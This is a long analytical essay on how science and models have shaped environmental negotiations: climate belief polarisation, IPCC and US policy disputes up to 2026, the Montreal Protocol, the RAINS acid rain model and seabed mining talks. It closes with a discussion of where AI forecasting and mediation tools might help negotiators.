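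Public doubt about climate change is probably not the main obstacle to climate policy worldwide. In a survey of 125 countries published in 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues found that 89% of people wanted their government to do more about climate change, and 69% said they would give 1% of their income. People may not give what they say they would, but we wouldn't expect these results if lobbyists had persuaded most people that climate change isn't a problem.

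### Does more science make disputes worse?

In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argued that research can worsen a conflict even when everyone is honest. Nature is complex enough that different disciplines produce different true facts about it. An ecologist and a plant geneticist will notice different risks and benefits in the same genetically modified maize, and each side in a dispute can choose the expert whose facts suit it. More research gives both sides more facts to choose from. At Yucca Mountain, the proposed site for American nuclear waste, years of study left scientists less sure how fast water moves through the rock. Sarewitz proposed that people argue openly about values first, then use science to pursue the goal they agree on.

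The social cost of carbon fits his argument well, since a government can find a respectable estimate for almost any policy, but the history of the temperature record fits it less well. In the 1990s, a satellite record compiled by John Christy and Roy Spencer showed hardly any warming in the lower atmosphere, and opponents of climate policy cited it constantly. Other researchers then found that the record didn't allow properly for the satellites' sinking orbits, and later that one of its corrections had the wrong sign. In 2006 a US government report, with Christy among its authors, concluded that the large discrepancy with surface temperatures no longer existed. More research had largely settled the factual question, but opponents of climate policy moved on to other arguments.

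Evidence also changed policy on leaded petrol. In 1982 the Reagan administration was considering looser limits on lead. A national health survey then showed that the average American's blood lead had fallen by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the decline in leaded petrol use. The EPA instead cut the permitted amount by about 90%, over the objections of lead manufacturers. But one agency could decide, and refiners were already making unleaded petrol for newer cars. Facts can settle a policy when the losers are few and easy to overrule, though Sarewitz seems right that they can't settle a conflict over who should lose.

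### Why informed people disagree more

Dan Kahan and colleagues tested in 2012 whether people disagree about climate change because they don't understand science. They gave 1,540 American adults a test of scientific knowledge and numeracy and asked how serious a risk climate change posed. People with high scores were slightly less worried on average. They were also more divided, when they should have agreed more if ignorance caused the disagreement. Higher scorers were a little more worried than lower scorers if they held egalitarian and communal values, and less worried if they favoured hierarchy and individual freedom.

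Kahan explained this as a kind of free riding. One voter's opinion has practically no effect on the climate, but it can hurt the voter if it offends friends and colleagues. So it makes sense for each person to believe what their group believes, and people who are good with numbers are better at finding reasons to do so.

In 2017, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found the same pattern in another US survey, for climate change and other subjects such as evolution. But the pattern may be largely American. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues compared 24 countries in 2018 and found a clear link between conservatism and climate scepticism in only about a quarter of them. The link was stronger where emissions per person were high, which suggests that the industries at stake help create the division.

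Knowing about climate change may also affect people differently from knowing about science in general. In a 2016 study of six countries, Jing Shi and colleagues found that people who knew more about the causes of climate change were more concerned about it, even after allowing for their values.

Other psychologists, including Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, point out that people can disagree about the same evidence without reasoning badly, because they trust different sources. Suppose Ann and Bob each think there is a 50% chance that humans are causing most of the warming, and a scientific panel then reports that they are. Both think the panel would say so 95% of the time if it were true. Ann thinks it would say so 5% of the time if it were false, but Bob thinks its members depend on climate grants and puts this at 90%. By Bayes' rule, their new estimates should be

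Ann: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05) = 95%

Bob: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

A second report from the same panel would hardly change Bob's mind either. He needs a reason to trust the panel, and he would also need a reason to trust an AI forecaster.

Telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change helps a little. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested this with 10,527 people in 27 countries in a 2024 study. Participants' estimates of the agreement among scientists rose by about half a standard deviation. Their belief in human-caused climate change rose by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and their support for public action didn't rise.

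### How governments approve the science

The IPCC's procedures are meant to create the kind of trust that Bob lacks. Scientists write its reports and respond to comments from experts and governments. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse wording that the full report doesn't support. A government that has approved a sentence will find it hard to dismiss that sentence later as activism.

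Because governments must approve the IPCC's summaries, their delegates bargain over the wording. In 1995 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the finding of a human influence on the climate, and delegates compromised on the word "discernible". In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped write that year's report, complained that governments had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's section on international cooperation. Delegates had objected to text that might weaken their position in the climate talks. The deleted text remained in the full report, which few ministers read.

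Approving a report doesn't always bind governments to its findings. In October 2018 the IPCC approved its report on 1.5°C of warming, though the US delegation said that accepting it didn't mean endorsing its findings. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The final text welcomed the report's "timely completion", which every party could accept because it didn't refer to the contents.

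### The dispute over the next reports

Governments are now fighting over when the science should appear. The IPCC is writing three main reports for its seventh assessment, on climate science, impacts and mitigation (cutting emissions). The Paris Agreement's next global stocktake, a review of collective progress that is supposed to inform new national pledges, ends at COP33 in late 2028. In October 2026, in Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options they were left with:

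| Option | Climate science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, and even the fastest option would deliver only the first report by then. The dispute is therefore over whether ministers will have new reports on impacts and mitigation when they meet at COP33.

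Many rich countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three IPCC reports in 2028. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) names Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among those resisting. They argue that a slower schedule would protect scientific rigour and give more countries time to take part. Their complaint is partly reasonable, since the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025. But Climate Analytics (2025) reports that longer government review periods did not win over the opponents at a 2025 meeting in Lima, which suggests that workload was not their only concern.

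The dispute then spread to the IPCC's budget. Carbon Brief reported that in March 2026 Saudi Arabia warned that putting off the timetable discussion risked leaving the budget unapproved. Without an approved budget, the IPCC's secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has. At an online meeting in early December, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). More than 30 African countries had warned that poor internet and electricity would make it hard for them to attend the meeting, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to.

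Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments again put off deciding the timetable, until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later date have got one without persuading anyone, because the consensus rule let them block a decision by continuing to refuse an earlier date.

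### The US endangerment finding

Climate evidence had legal force in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and that the EPA had to decide on scientific grounds whether they were dangerous. In 2009 the agency found that they endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it to regulate emissions from new vehicles. Anyone who wanted to end those rules permanently had to overturn the finding or get around it.

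In 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. It cited a draft report by five researchers chosen by the energy secretary, including John Christy and Roy Spencer. More than 85 scientists published a detailed rebuttal, and the US National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute".

The EPA repealed the finding anyway on 12 February 2026. It now argued mainly that the Clean Air Act doesn't authorise it to regulate vehicles because of global climate change, and also that such rules would be futile. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes a court motion by about 20 states, several cities and environmental groups. They complain that the EPA stopped relying on the five researchers' report and added a new futility analysis that nobody had been able to comment on. Menton,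 who supports the repeal, considers the complaint trivial and thinks it is meant to cause delay.

The critics seem to have won the scientific argument, at least to the extent that the EPA stopped relying on the report, but the result was the same. The futility argument is that American vehicles produce too small a share of world emissions for rules on them to matter much. It doesn't require doubting the science, and any country could make it about its own cars. This is the logic of free riding, presented as a legal argument. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2007, when it noted that US transport produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide.

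The repeal remains in force while the courts consider it. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) reports that the first challengers sued on 18 February, and that in April the appeals court set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the case was still pending on 19 November, as was a separate one over the repeal of limits for power plants.

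The repeal could also hurt oil companies in court. Communities in Colorado are suing them for climate damage under state law, and the Supreme Court is considering whether federal law prevents this. It is harder to argue that federal law already deals with greenhouse gases when the EPA says it has no power to regulate them. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) quotes an environmental lawyer who accuses the agency of trying to "have their cake and eat it, too".

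### American scientists without their government

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC and, on the same day, the UN climate convention. The IPCC has no formal exit process because any UN member may take part, so a government leaves in practice by not attending. US officials had already missed both of the panel's meetings in 2025, the first US absences since it was founded in 1988, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal. NASA also ended its contract for the staff who support the mitigation report. The United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, roughly $67 million, but gave nothing in 2025.

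Universities and charities have taken over part of the federal government's role in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* describes an alliance of American universities, hosted by the American Geophysical Union, that nominated more than 280 authors in April 2025 and raises money for their travel. More than 70 US experts are serving the panel in some role. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* counts 46 US authors on the three main reports, down from 210 two assessments ago but still more than from any other country. But the alliance can't approve a summary for the government, so a later administration could say the United States never agreed to it.

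At home, the administration proposed far more cuts than it made:

| Programme | Proposal or order | Result | Who stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Earth science | Halve the 2026 budget and end the OCO carbon dioxide missions | Congress cut NASA's total science budget by only about 1% | – |
| Research arm of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, including its Mauna Loa observatory | Close it | Congress kept funding it | The Scripps Institution already kept its own carbon dioxide record there |
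| National Climate Assessment | Dismiss the nearly 400 authors | Done in April 2025; earlier reports also came off the official website | Two scientific societies invited papers for a replacement collection |
| Database of billion-dollar disasters | Stop updating it | Done in May 2025 | The non-profit Climate Central revived it |

In a budget passed in January 2026, Congress rejected most of the cuts that needed its approval, but the administration mostly carried out the cuts it could make alone. Outsiders can replace a report or a database much more easily than a satellite, though the replacement doesn't have the same standing. A 1990 law requires the government to produce the National Climate Assessment, and lawyers can hold an agency to its own official findings in a way they can't hold it to a journal article.

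The United States also failed to submit its emissions inventory to the UN in 2025. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained the unpublished figures through a freedom of information request and released them. Robbie Andrew, of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, told Carbon Brief that outsiders can "get pretty close" to the official carbon dioxide figures for now. Outsiders can estimate these figures because the government still publishes detailed data on energy use, but it could stop. Emissions from farming and land use, and of gases other than carbon dioxide, are far harder to estimate.

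## Environmental treaties where science and models helped

*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that since 1987 companies have stopped making 99% of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Europe's sulphur emissions, the main cause of acid rain, have fallen by about 80% since 1990. In both cases governments took on profitable, decades-old industries, and scientists or modellers worked closely with the negotiators. The negotiators of a treaty on seabed mining trusted a computer model and used it to reach a deal on money, but the United States then refused to sign the treaty.

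### How governments phased out CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) don't burn and aren't very poisonous, so chemical companies had sold them since the 1930s for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift unchanged into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, though nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

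The forecasts then became less alarming for several years. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that steady CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%.

DuPont was the largest CFC producer, with about a quarter of the world market. In a position statement, the company said it had favoured waiting for more research because any depletion would be gradual and measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont had already identified a replacement, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace report, accuses the company of suspending its research on alternatives once President Reagan took office and the threat of regulation receded.

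In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40%. No model had predicted this ozone hole, and scientists were still arguing about its cause when 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions. They agreed to freeze CFC use and then halve it by 1999.

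DuPont accepted the idea of international limits on CFCs in 1986, but in early March 1988 its chief executive was still telling US senators that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts. On 15 March, a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Two parts of the treaty made it costly to stay outside or attractive to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later products that contained them. Suppose ten countries trade with one another, joining costs a country $2 billion, and each member and non-member pair lose $1 billion apiece because they can't trade. With five members, an outsider loses $5 billion by staying out. Joining would cost it $6 billion, made up of the $2 billion cost of joining and $4 billion in lost trade with the four remaining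 outsiders, so it stays out. With six members, staying out costs $6 billion and joining costs $5 billion, so it joins, and the other outsiders have even more reason to follow. A treaty like this needs a large group to start together. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it.

The other part was money. Poorer countries had an extra ten years to make their cuts, but India and China still stayed out because they planned to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion, most of it spent on grants.

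The members also made the treaty easy to strengthen. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for any chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds everyone without new ratification. In practice they have decided by consensus, but no single objector can count on stopping them. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

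Monitoring has worked well here too. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some producers, and emissions fell back within about two years. UNEP's methane alerts usually give a far more precise location, but few of them concern emissions subject to a binding limit.

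HFC-134a and related gases don't harm ozone, but they are greenhouse gases, many of them thousands of times as strong as carbon dioxide. In Kigali in 2016, the members agreed to cut these HFCs by 80–85% over three decades. This should prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which have resisted limits on fossil fuels for thirty years, accepted these binding limits, though they and other hot countries got a later schedule. The US Senate approved the Kigali amendment by 69 to 27 in 2022. American chemical companies supported it, having already developed replacements to sell.

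### Science, substitutes or self-interest

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the Montreal Protocol's success mostly to American self-interest. He cites a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimate that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Had the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. For the Kyoto Protocol, he uses an estimate that the United States would pay $325 billion and gain $12 billion.

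Like the social cost of carbon, the $3.6 trillion figure depends on the discount rate. But the benefits are 170 times the costs, so no ordinary rate would change the decision, unlike in the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus.

Self-interest also helps explain why countries with access to the same studies disagreed and later swapped sides. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag and Dinan summarise Sunstein's observation that the United States pressed for limits on ozone-depleting chemicals while Britain was reluctant, and that the two later reversed roles on greenhouse gases.

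Some scholars think the producers' interests mattered more. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's money in the air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international rules offered DuPont a more lucrative market for new chemicals. The company also faced the threat of American rules that wouldn't apply to its foreign competitors. Falkner (2005) likewise objects to accounts in which governments make the rules and companies merely follow them, because companies largely control which technologies become available.

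Still, cheap substitutes for CFCs weren't available in 1987. DuPont had a promising molecule but no factory to make it on a large scale, and little reason to build one while CFCs remained legal and cheaper. Many users later managed without any replacement gas. Some electronics companies that had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, for example, changed their soldering process so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. The treaty helped make the substitutes cheap, much as German subsidies did for solar panels.

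Edward Parson's 2003 history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, puts more weight on how governments organised the science. An international assessment in 1986 united the leading researchers behind one report, which made it harder for each side to pick its own experts. After 1987, the treaty's members set up panels that included engineers from companies that used CFCs. These engineers knew which uses their companies could give up, and they solved one another's problems, repeatedly showing that faster cuts were possible. The panels therefore produced useful information about costs from people who would otherwise have had a reason to exaggerate them.

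Barrett, whose model explains why so few countries sign demanding treaties, argued in a 2003 book that the trade measures and the fund were essential. The United States may have led because it stood to benefit greatly, but that doesn't explain why India joined.

These accounts explain different steps, so they conflict less than they seem to. Scientists put the problem on the agenda and later persuaded governments to go from a 50% cut to a full phase-out. The United States and its largest producer supported the treaty because of the size of the benefit and the prospect of new sales, while countries with less to gain joined because of the money and the trade measures. It's hard to argue that better forecasts were the main reason for the agreement, since the forecasts of the early 1980s were poor, with a much worse record than climate models have, and gave governments reason to do less.

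### How RAINS worked

Sulphur from burning coal and oil can drift for hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid rain. In 1985, 21 countries each agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30%. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they chose this uniform target without an integrated model. But a tonne of sulphur does far more harm on thin Scandinavian soil than on limestone, which neutralises acid.

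The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, built a model called RAINS to take this into account. It has four parts.

RAINS estimates sulphur emissions for each country and type of plant by multiplying the fuel burned by its sulphur content and by the share of that sulphur that escapes through the chimney. It also includes the costs of reducing emissions with measures such as cleaner fuel or scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the smoke.

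A table built from weather models and measurements gives the fraction of each country's sulphur that lands in each square of a grid covering Europe. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* explains that such tables also show how much of a country's pollution falls on its own territory.

**Sensitivity.** Each square has a critical load, the most sulphur it can receive each year without likely long-term harm to its ecosystems. This limit depends largely on the soil. National scientists drew up most of the critical load maps for their own countries.

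**Optimisation.** Users choose how much protection they want, and the computer searches for the cheapest set of national cuts that provides it.

In a made-up example, countries A and B each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur a year. One group of lakes receives 20% of A's sulphur and 10% of B's, or 30,000 tonnes in total, but can tolerate only 20,000. Cutting emissions by a tonne costs €500 in A and €300 in B.

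Keeping a tonne out of the lakes costs less in A, even though each tonne of emissions is cheaper to cut in B. It takes a cut of five tonnes in A, costing €2,500, or ten in B, costing €3,000. The cheapest plan is therefore for A to cut 50,000 tonnes for €25 million and for B to cut nothing. Achieving the same result with equal percentage cuts would cost €26.7 million. The real saving could be much larger, because RAINS covered dozens of countries with very different costs and soils.

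Unlike C-ROADS, RAINS could generate national pledges as well as calculate their effects. It also avoided some of the disputes over DICE, because it didn't put a price on a dead lake or discount the welfare of future generations. Negotiators decided how much nature to protect, and the model estimated what that would cost and which countries could do it most cheaply. It didn't determine who should pay. In the example, A would pay the whole cost even if the lakes were in a third country.

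### What negotiators did with the results

Before the second sulphur treaty was signed in Oslo in 1994, modellers showed that Europe couldn't get below the critical loads everywhere, even with the best available equipment. The negotiators settled on closing 60% of the gap between the sulphur that fell in 1990 and the critical loads. Modellers then used RAINS to calculate a different emissions figure for each country.

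The final promises varied by country, as the model's results suggested they should. Germany promised a cut of 87% from 1980 levels by 2005, Britain 80% by 2010, Spain 35% by 2000 and Greece 4% by 2010. But governments treated the model's figures as a starting point for bargaining. The 60% plan required Britain to cut by almost 80% by 2000, but Britain promised only 50% by then and put off the 80% cut until 2010. Under the treaty, countries also agreed to respect critical loads only "as far as possible, without entailing excessive costs".

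The next treaty, signed in Gothenburg in 1999, was more complicated. According to IIASA, it set national ceilings for 2010 on four pollutants: sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds. Some of these contribute to several problems. Nitrogen oxides, for example, acidify soil, over-fertilise it and help form ozone near the ground, where it harms lungs and crops.

The European Commission also used RAINS in 1999, to propose its own ceilings for the 15 EU members. These give a rough idea of how far the Gothenburg ceilings departed from a least-cost plan:

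| Pollutant | Commission's proposal, thousand tonnes | Gothenburg ceiling for the same countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 3,634 | 4,059 | 12% higher |
| Nitrogen oxides | 5,923 | 6,671 | 13% higher |
| Volatile organic compounds | 5,581 | 6,600 | 18% higher |

Governments therefore allowed somewhat more pollution than the plan did, but stayed fairly close to it. The comparison isn't exact, because the Commission and the Gothenburg negotiators had slightly different environmental goals.

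IIASA's *The RAINS Model* claims that negotiators could not have reached the multi-pollutant agreement without a model like it. IIASA developed the model, so the claim deserves some scepticism, but it is plausible for Gothenburg because nobody could have worked out so many trade-offs by hand. It is harder to believe for sulphur alone. The United States had spent ten years on a large scientific assessment of acid rain, but *Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations* points out that Congress legislated before it was finished. The 1990 law cut sulphur from power stations by much more than half.

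The model may also have changed behaviour less than the targets suggest. Michael Finus and Sigve Tjøtta concluded in 2003 that the Oslo targets demanded little more than countries would have done out of self-interest. Much of a country's sulphur falls within its own borders, so it benefits directly from cutting emissions. West Germany opposed strict limits until about 1982, when reports of dying forests changed public opinion. In Britain, power companies began replacing coal with natural gas in the 1990s, mainly because gas was cheap, and this made the promised 80% cut much easier to achieve. EU law also bound member states, and a court could enforce it.

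### A cost model for mines that did not exist

In the 1970s several groups of companies hoped to collect manganese nodules from the deep seabed. These lumps, often about the size of a potato, also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Governments were negotiating a Law of the Sea treaty at the time, and most wanted miners to pay an international authority acting on behalf of humanity. They had to settle what kinds of payment a miner would make, when it would pay and how much (Pal 1979, *Financial Arrangements*). UN conference documents list the payment question among the "hard-core issues".

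Nobody had ever run such a mine. Developing countries expected huge profits and wanted large payments, some of them before mining began. Industrial countries warned that such terms would kill the industry. Each side suspected the other of inventing its figures.

A team at MIT led by J. D. Nyhart had published a cost model in 1978 that covered every stage from exploration to processing plants and estimated a return of about 18% a year in its main case. The US government had paid for the model, which might have ruined its credibility, but the team answered questions from all parties, and its results were awkward for both sides. Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the talks on finance, credits campaign groups in his lecture outline *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III* with bringing independent experts to meet delegates and helping developing countries close the knowledge gap.

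The model showed developing countries that early payments would harm a mine far more than they would help the authority. Suppose a company pays $60 million ten years before it sells any metal, and needs a return of 15% a year. By then it must earn back

$60 million × 1.15¹⁰ = $243 million

If the authority could earn 5% on its money, the early payment would grow to only $98 million after ten years. Both sides would therefore prefer a payment of, say, $150 million once production starts.

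Industrial countries also learned from the model that a mine could afford to share a lot of its profit in good years. The delegates agreed on a fairly low annual fee before production and a choice of payment systems after that. One system combined a small charge on output with a share of the profits, which rose from 35% for a poor project to as much as 70% for a very profitable one. Because the payments depended on actual profits, the two sides no longer had to agree on how profitable mining would be.

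In *The computer as mediator* (1981), James Sebenius, who worked on the talks, explains that a credible model lets negotiators say they have learned something instead of admitting they have given way. Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, also write that the simulation helped bring consensus, though Nyhart is judging his own work here. Koh also helped by moving the bargaining from a meeting of about 140 delegations to a group of about 30 experts, and then to four negotiators, one from the United States and three from developing countries.

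After President Reagan took office in 1981, he ordered a review of the wider treaty. His administration objected to limits on production, to rules that would make companies share their technology, and to the possibility that other countries could later amend the treaty without American consent. The conference adopted the treaty in 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, but the vote couldn't make any country join. The United States voted against it and, like Britain and West Germany, didn't sign it. Sebenius had warned that a model may be irrelevant when the parties' basic values clash.

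The prospects for mining were collapsing too. The MIT team's revised model, described in *A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (Nyhart, Triantafyllou et al., 1984), put the return at 9% in the main case, with a range from −6% to 22%. The team admitted that "no one knows with confidence what a deep ocean mining project will cost". Broadus and Hoagland (1984) observed that the mining groups had almost no major activity left except securing legal claims to promising sites.

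In 1990 the UN secretary-general began informal consultations to rescue the treaty, as described in the International Seabed Authority's *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (2002). They led to a new agreement in 1994 that dropped the production limits and the compulsory sharing of technology. It also replaced the detailed financial terms that the MIT model had helped to produce with general principles. No company ever paid under the original terms. Most industrial countries joined, but the US Senate never ratified the treaty.

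The International Seabed Authority, which the treaty created, later hired MIT researchers to compare ways of charging miners, according to the MIT Materials Systems Laboratory's *Development of an Economic Model*. This time there were rival models. A comparison for the Authority found that four models of similar design, including a Chinese and a German one, gave widely differing results. Members were still negotiating the mining rules in July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Companies may also try to bypass the Authority. In March 2025, members objected when a subsidiary of The Metals Company planned to seek permission under American law instead, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–28 March 2025* (2025).

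### How the cases differ from climate

| | Ozone | Acid rain in Europe | Seabed mining | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main producers | About 20 chemical companies | Power stations and heavy industry | A handful of groups, none yet mining | Thousands of companies and many states |
| Substitutes | Costly at first, then cheap | Scrubbers, cleaner fuel, gas | Metals from mines on land | Cheap for much electricity, costly for some industries |
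| Assets at risk | About 2% of DuPont's sales | Mostly the cost of new equipment | Hoped-for profits | Trillions of dollars |
| Who gains from a deal | Nearly every country | Neighbours, and often the polluter | Miners and developing countries | Most people, but many of them decades later |
| Side payments | Grants for the extra cost | Very few | A share of future profits | Mostly loans, often late |
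| Penalty for staying out | Loss of trade | None in the treaties | Doubtful legal rights to a site | None |
| Trust in the experts | High after 1986 | High | High on costs | High for the IPCC, lower for cost models |

Trust in the modeller doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures, since negotiators trusted the MIT model and the deal still fell through. Trust did help negotiators use the models they had, and it took effort to build. Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, argues that all parties should accept a model, understand it at some level and feel that they own the process. Otherwise, Samarasan warns, politicians ignore the model unless it supports a position they already hold. IIASA did well by this standard because it had members from both sides of the Cold War and let governments check the data on their own countries.

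The larger differences are in what the losers stood to lose and whether they had another business to move into. DuPont could sell the replacement for CFCs. A power company could fit a scrubber, keep the station running and pass the cost on to its customers. Saudi Arabia has no comparable option for its oil. Climate policy also creates disputes about who would gain from warming, whereas nobody expected to gain from a thinner ozone layer. Magraw recalls in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* that parts of the US government disliked a 1990 conference on climate change because it discussed winners and losers.

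### Does agreement have to come early?

CFC makers had been in business for more than fifty years when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and coal power was far older when governments agreed to cut sulphur emissions. Both industries lobbied, questioned the science and won delays. So entrenched interests alone cannot explain why climate agreements are weak, and AI optimists are right that governments sometimes reach agreement after an industry is well established.

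Seabed mining suggests that starting early doesn't always make agreement easy. No mines existed yet, so no workers or towns depended on them. The parties were partly behind a veil of uncertainty because they didn't know how much anyone would earn, and both sides accepted the same model. The United States still didn't join. The objections came mainly from a government that objected on principle and from companies that hoped to mine, and the 1994 compromise came after most of those companies' hopes had faded.

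Some of the best evidence about entrenchment comes from differences within a single treaty. The Montreal Protocol also covers methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, apart from exemptions for critical uses. But California's strawberry growers and other American farmers argued that the alternatives were worse or too expensive, and the members let the United States use more than a third of its 1991 amount that year. The scientific panels, trade measures and voting rules were the same as for CFCs, but no company had a good replacement to sell, as DuPont did for CFCs. Farmers also faced smaller cuts under the Gothenburg Protocol. Its ceilings implied a 63% cut in Europe's sulphur emissions from 1990 levels, but only a 17% cut in ammonia, most of which comes from manure and fertiliser.

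## Which obstacles to agreement AI tools could remove

Negotiators can fail to agree because they dispute the facts, haven't found the right terms, expect others to cheat, can't settle who pays, or don't believe one another's promises. Someone may also have the power to block the deal. AI tools could plausibly help much more than climate tools have with finding terms and with detecting cheating without exposing secrets. They would help less with settling who pays and making promises believable, and least with blocking, which has caused much of the failure in climate policy.

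### Disputed facts

The nearest thing to an AI forecaster is a climate model backed by the IPCC, but the AI would have one advantage, quick feedback. Climate scientists waited decades to find out whether their projections were right, but an AI forecaster can answer thousands of questions about elections, harvests and prices, and anyone can score the answers within months. Bob, who distrusts climate panels because of their grants, could test the forecaster on subjects where no one's grant depends on the answer.

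A reader could also raise his own objections with a language model and get a response, which he can't do with an IPCC report. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with a language model lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

This is still a difference of degree. Accurate forecasts of next year's harvest are only weak evidence that a forecaster is right about 2080. Each side could also commission its own forecaster, much as governments can already choose between cost models. And some of the most important opponents of climate policy had good forecasts. Exxon's managers, for example, got them from their own staff.

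### Bargains nobody has found

Under a consensus rule, parties often have to trade one issue for another. Suppose a clause on trade would leave country A 5 points better off and country B 3 points worse off, while a clause on energy would leave A 3 points worse off and B 5 points better off. B would block the first clause and A the second, but both would accept the pair because each would gain 2 points.

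Such pairs quickly become harder to find as the agenda grows. If negotiators have 36 items on the agenda and three possible wordings for each, there are 3³⁶, or about 150 million billion, possible packages. RAINS also searched a large set of options, but it looked for the lowest cost of protecting nature and had no information about what each government would accept. An AI system that could question every delegation about its priorities, then search for a package they would all sign, would address that gap, which is one of the better arguments that AI tools differ in kind from earlier models.

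COP31 offers some evidence that better mediation was needed. In the UNFCCC's *Transcript of COP31 press conference with COP31 President of Negotiations* (2026), Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who ran the negotiations, said his team had spent a weekend working through 45 submissions, which totalled more than 500 pages and represented over 160 countries. The first draft included demands that other parties were sure to reject, such as that rich countries reach net zero in about three years.

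*How Chris Bowen blew his global climate moment* (Heath, Karp and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a second draft on Thursday, many negotiators saw only fragments of text until the next full version appeared shortly after midnight on Sunday. Some diplomats thought they could have worked through their differences with more time, but Bowen called the dispute over fossil fuels "unbridgeable". If the diplomats are right, software that reads 500 pages in minutes and shows each party how a change affects the rest of the package might have helped a lot.

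But negotiators also complained that the presidency shuttled between them instead of bringing them together. The AI mediator in Forethought's proposals would do much the same, because it hears each side in confidence. People who distrust a human go-between may not trust an AI one, even if it is faster.

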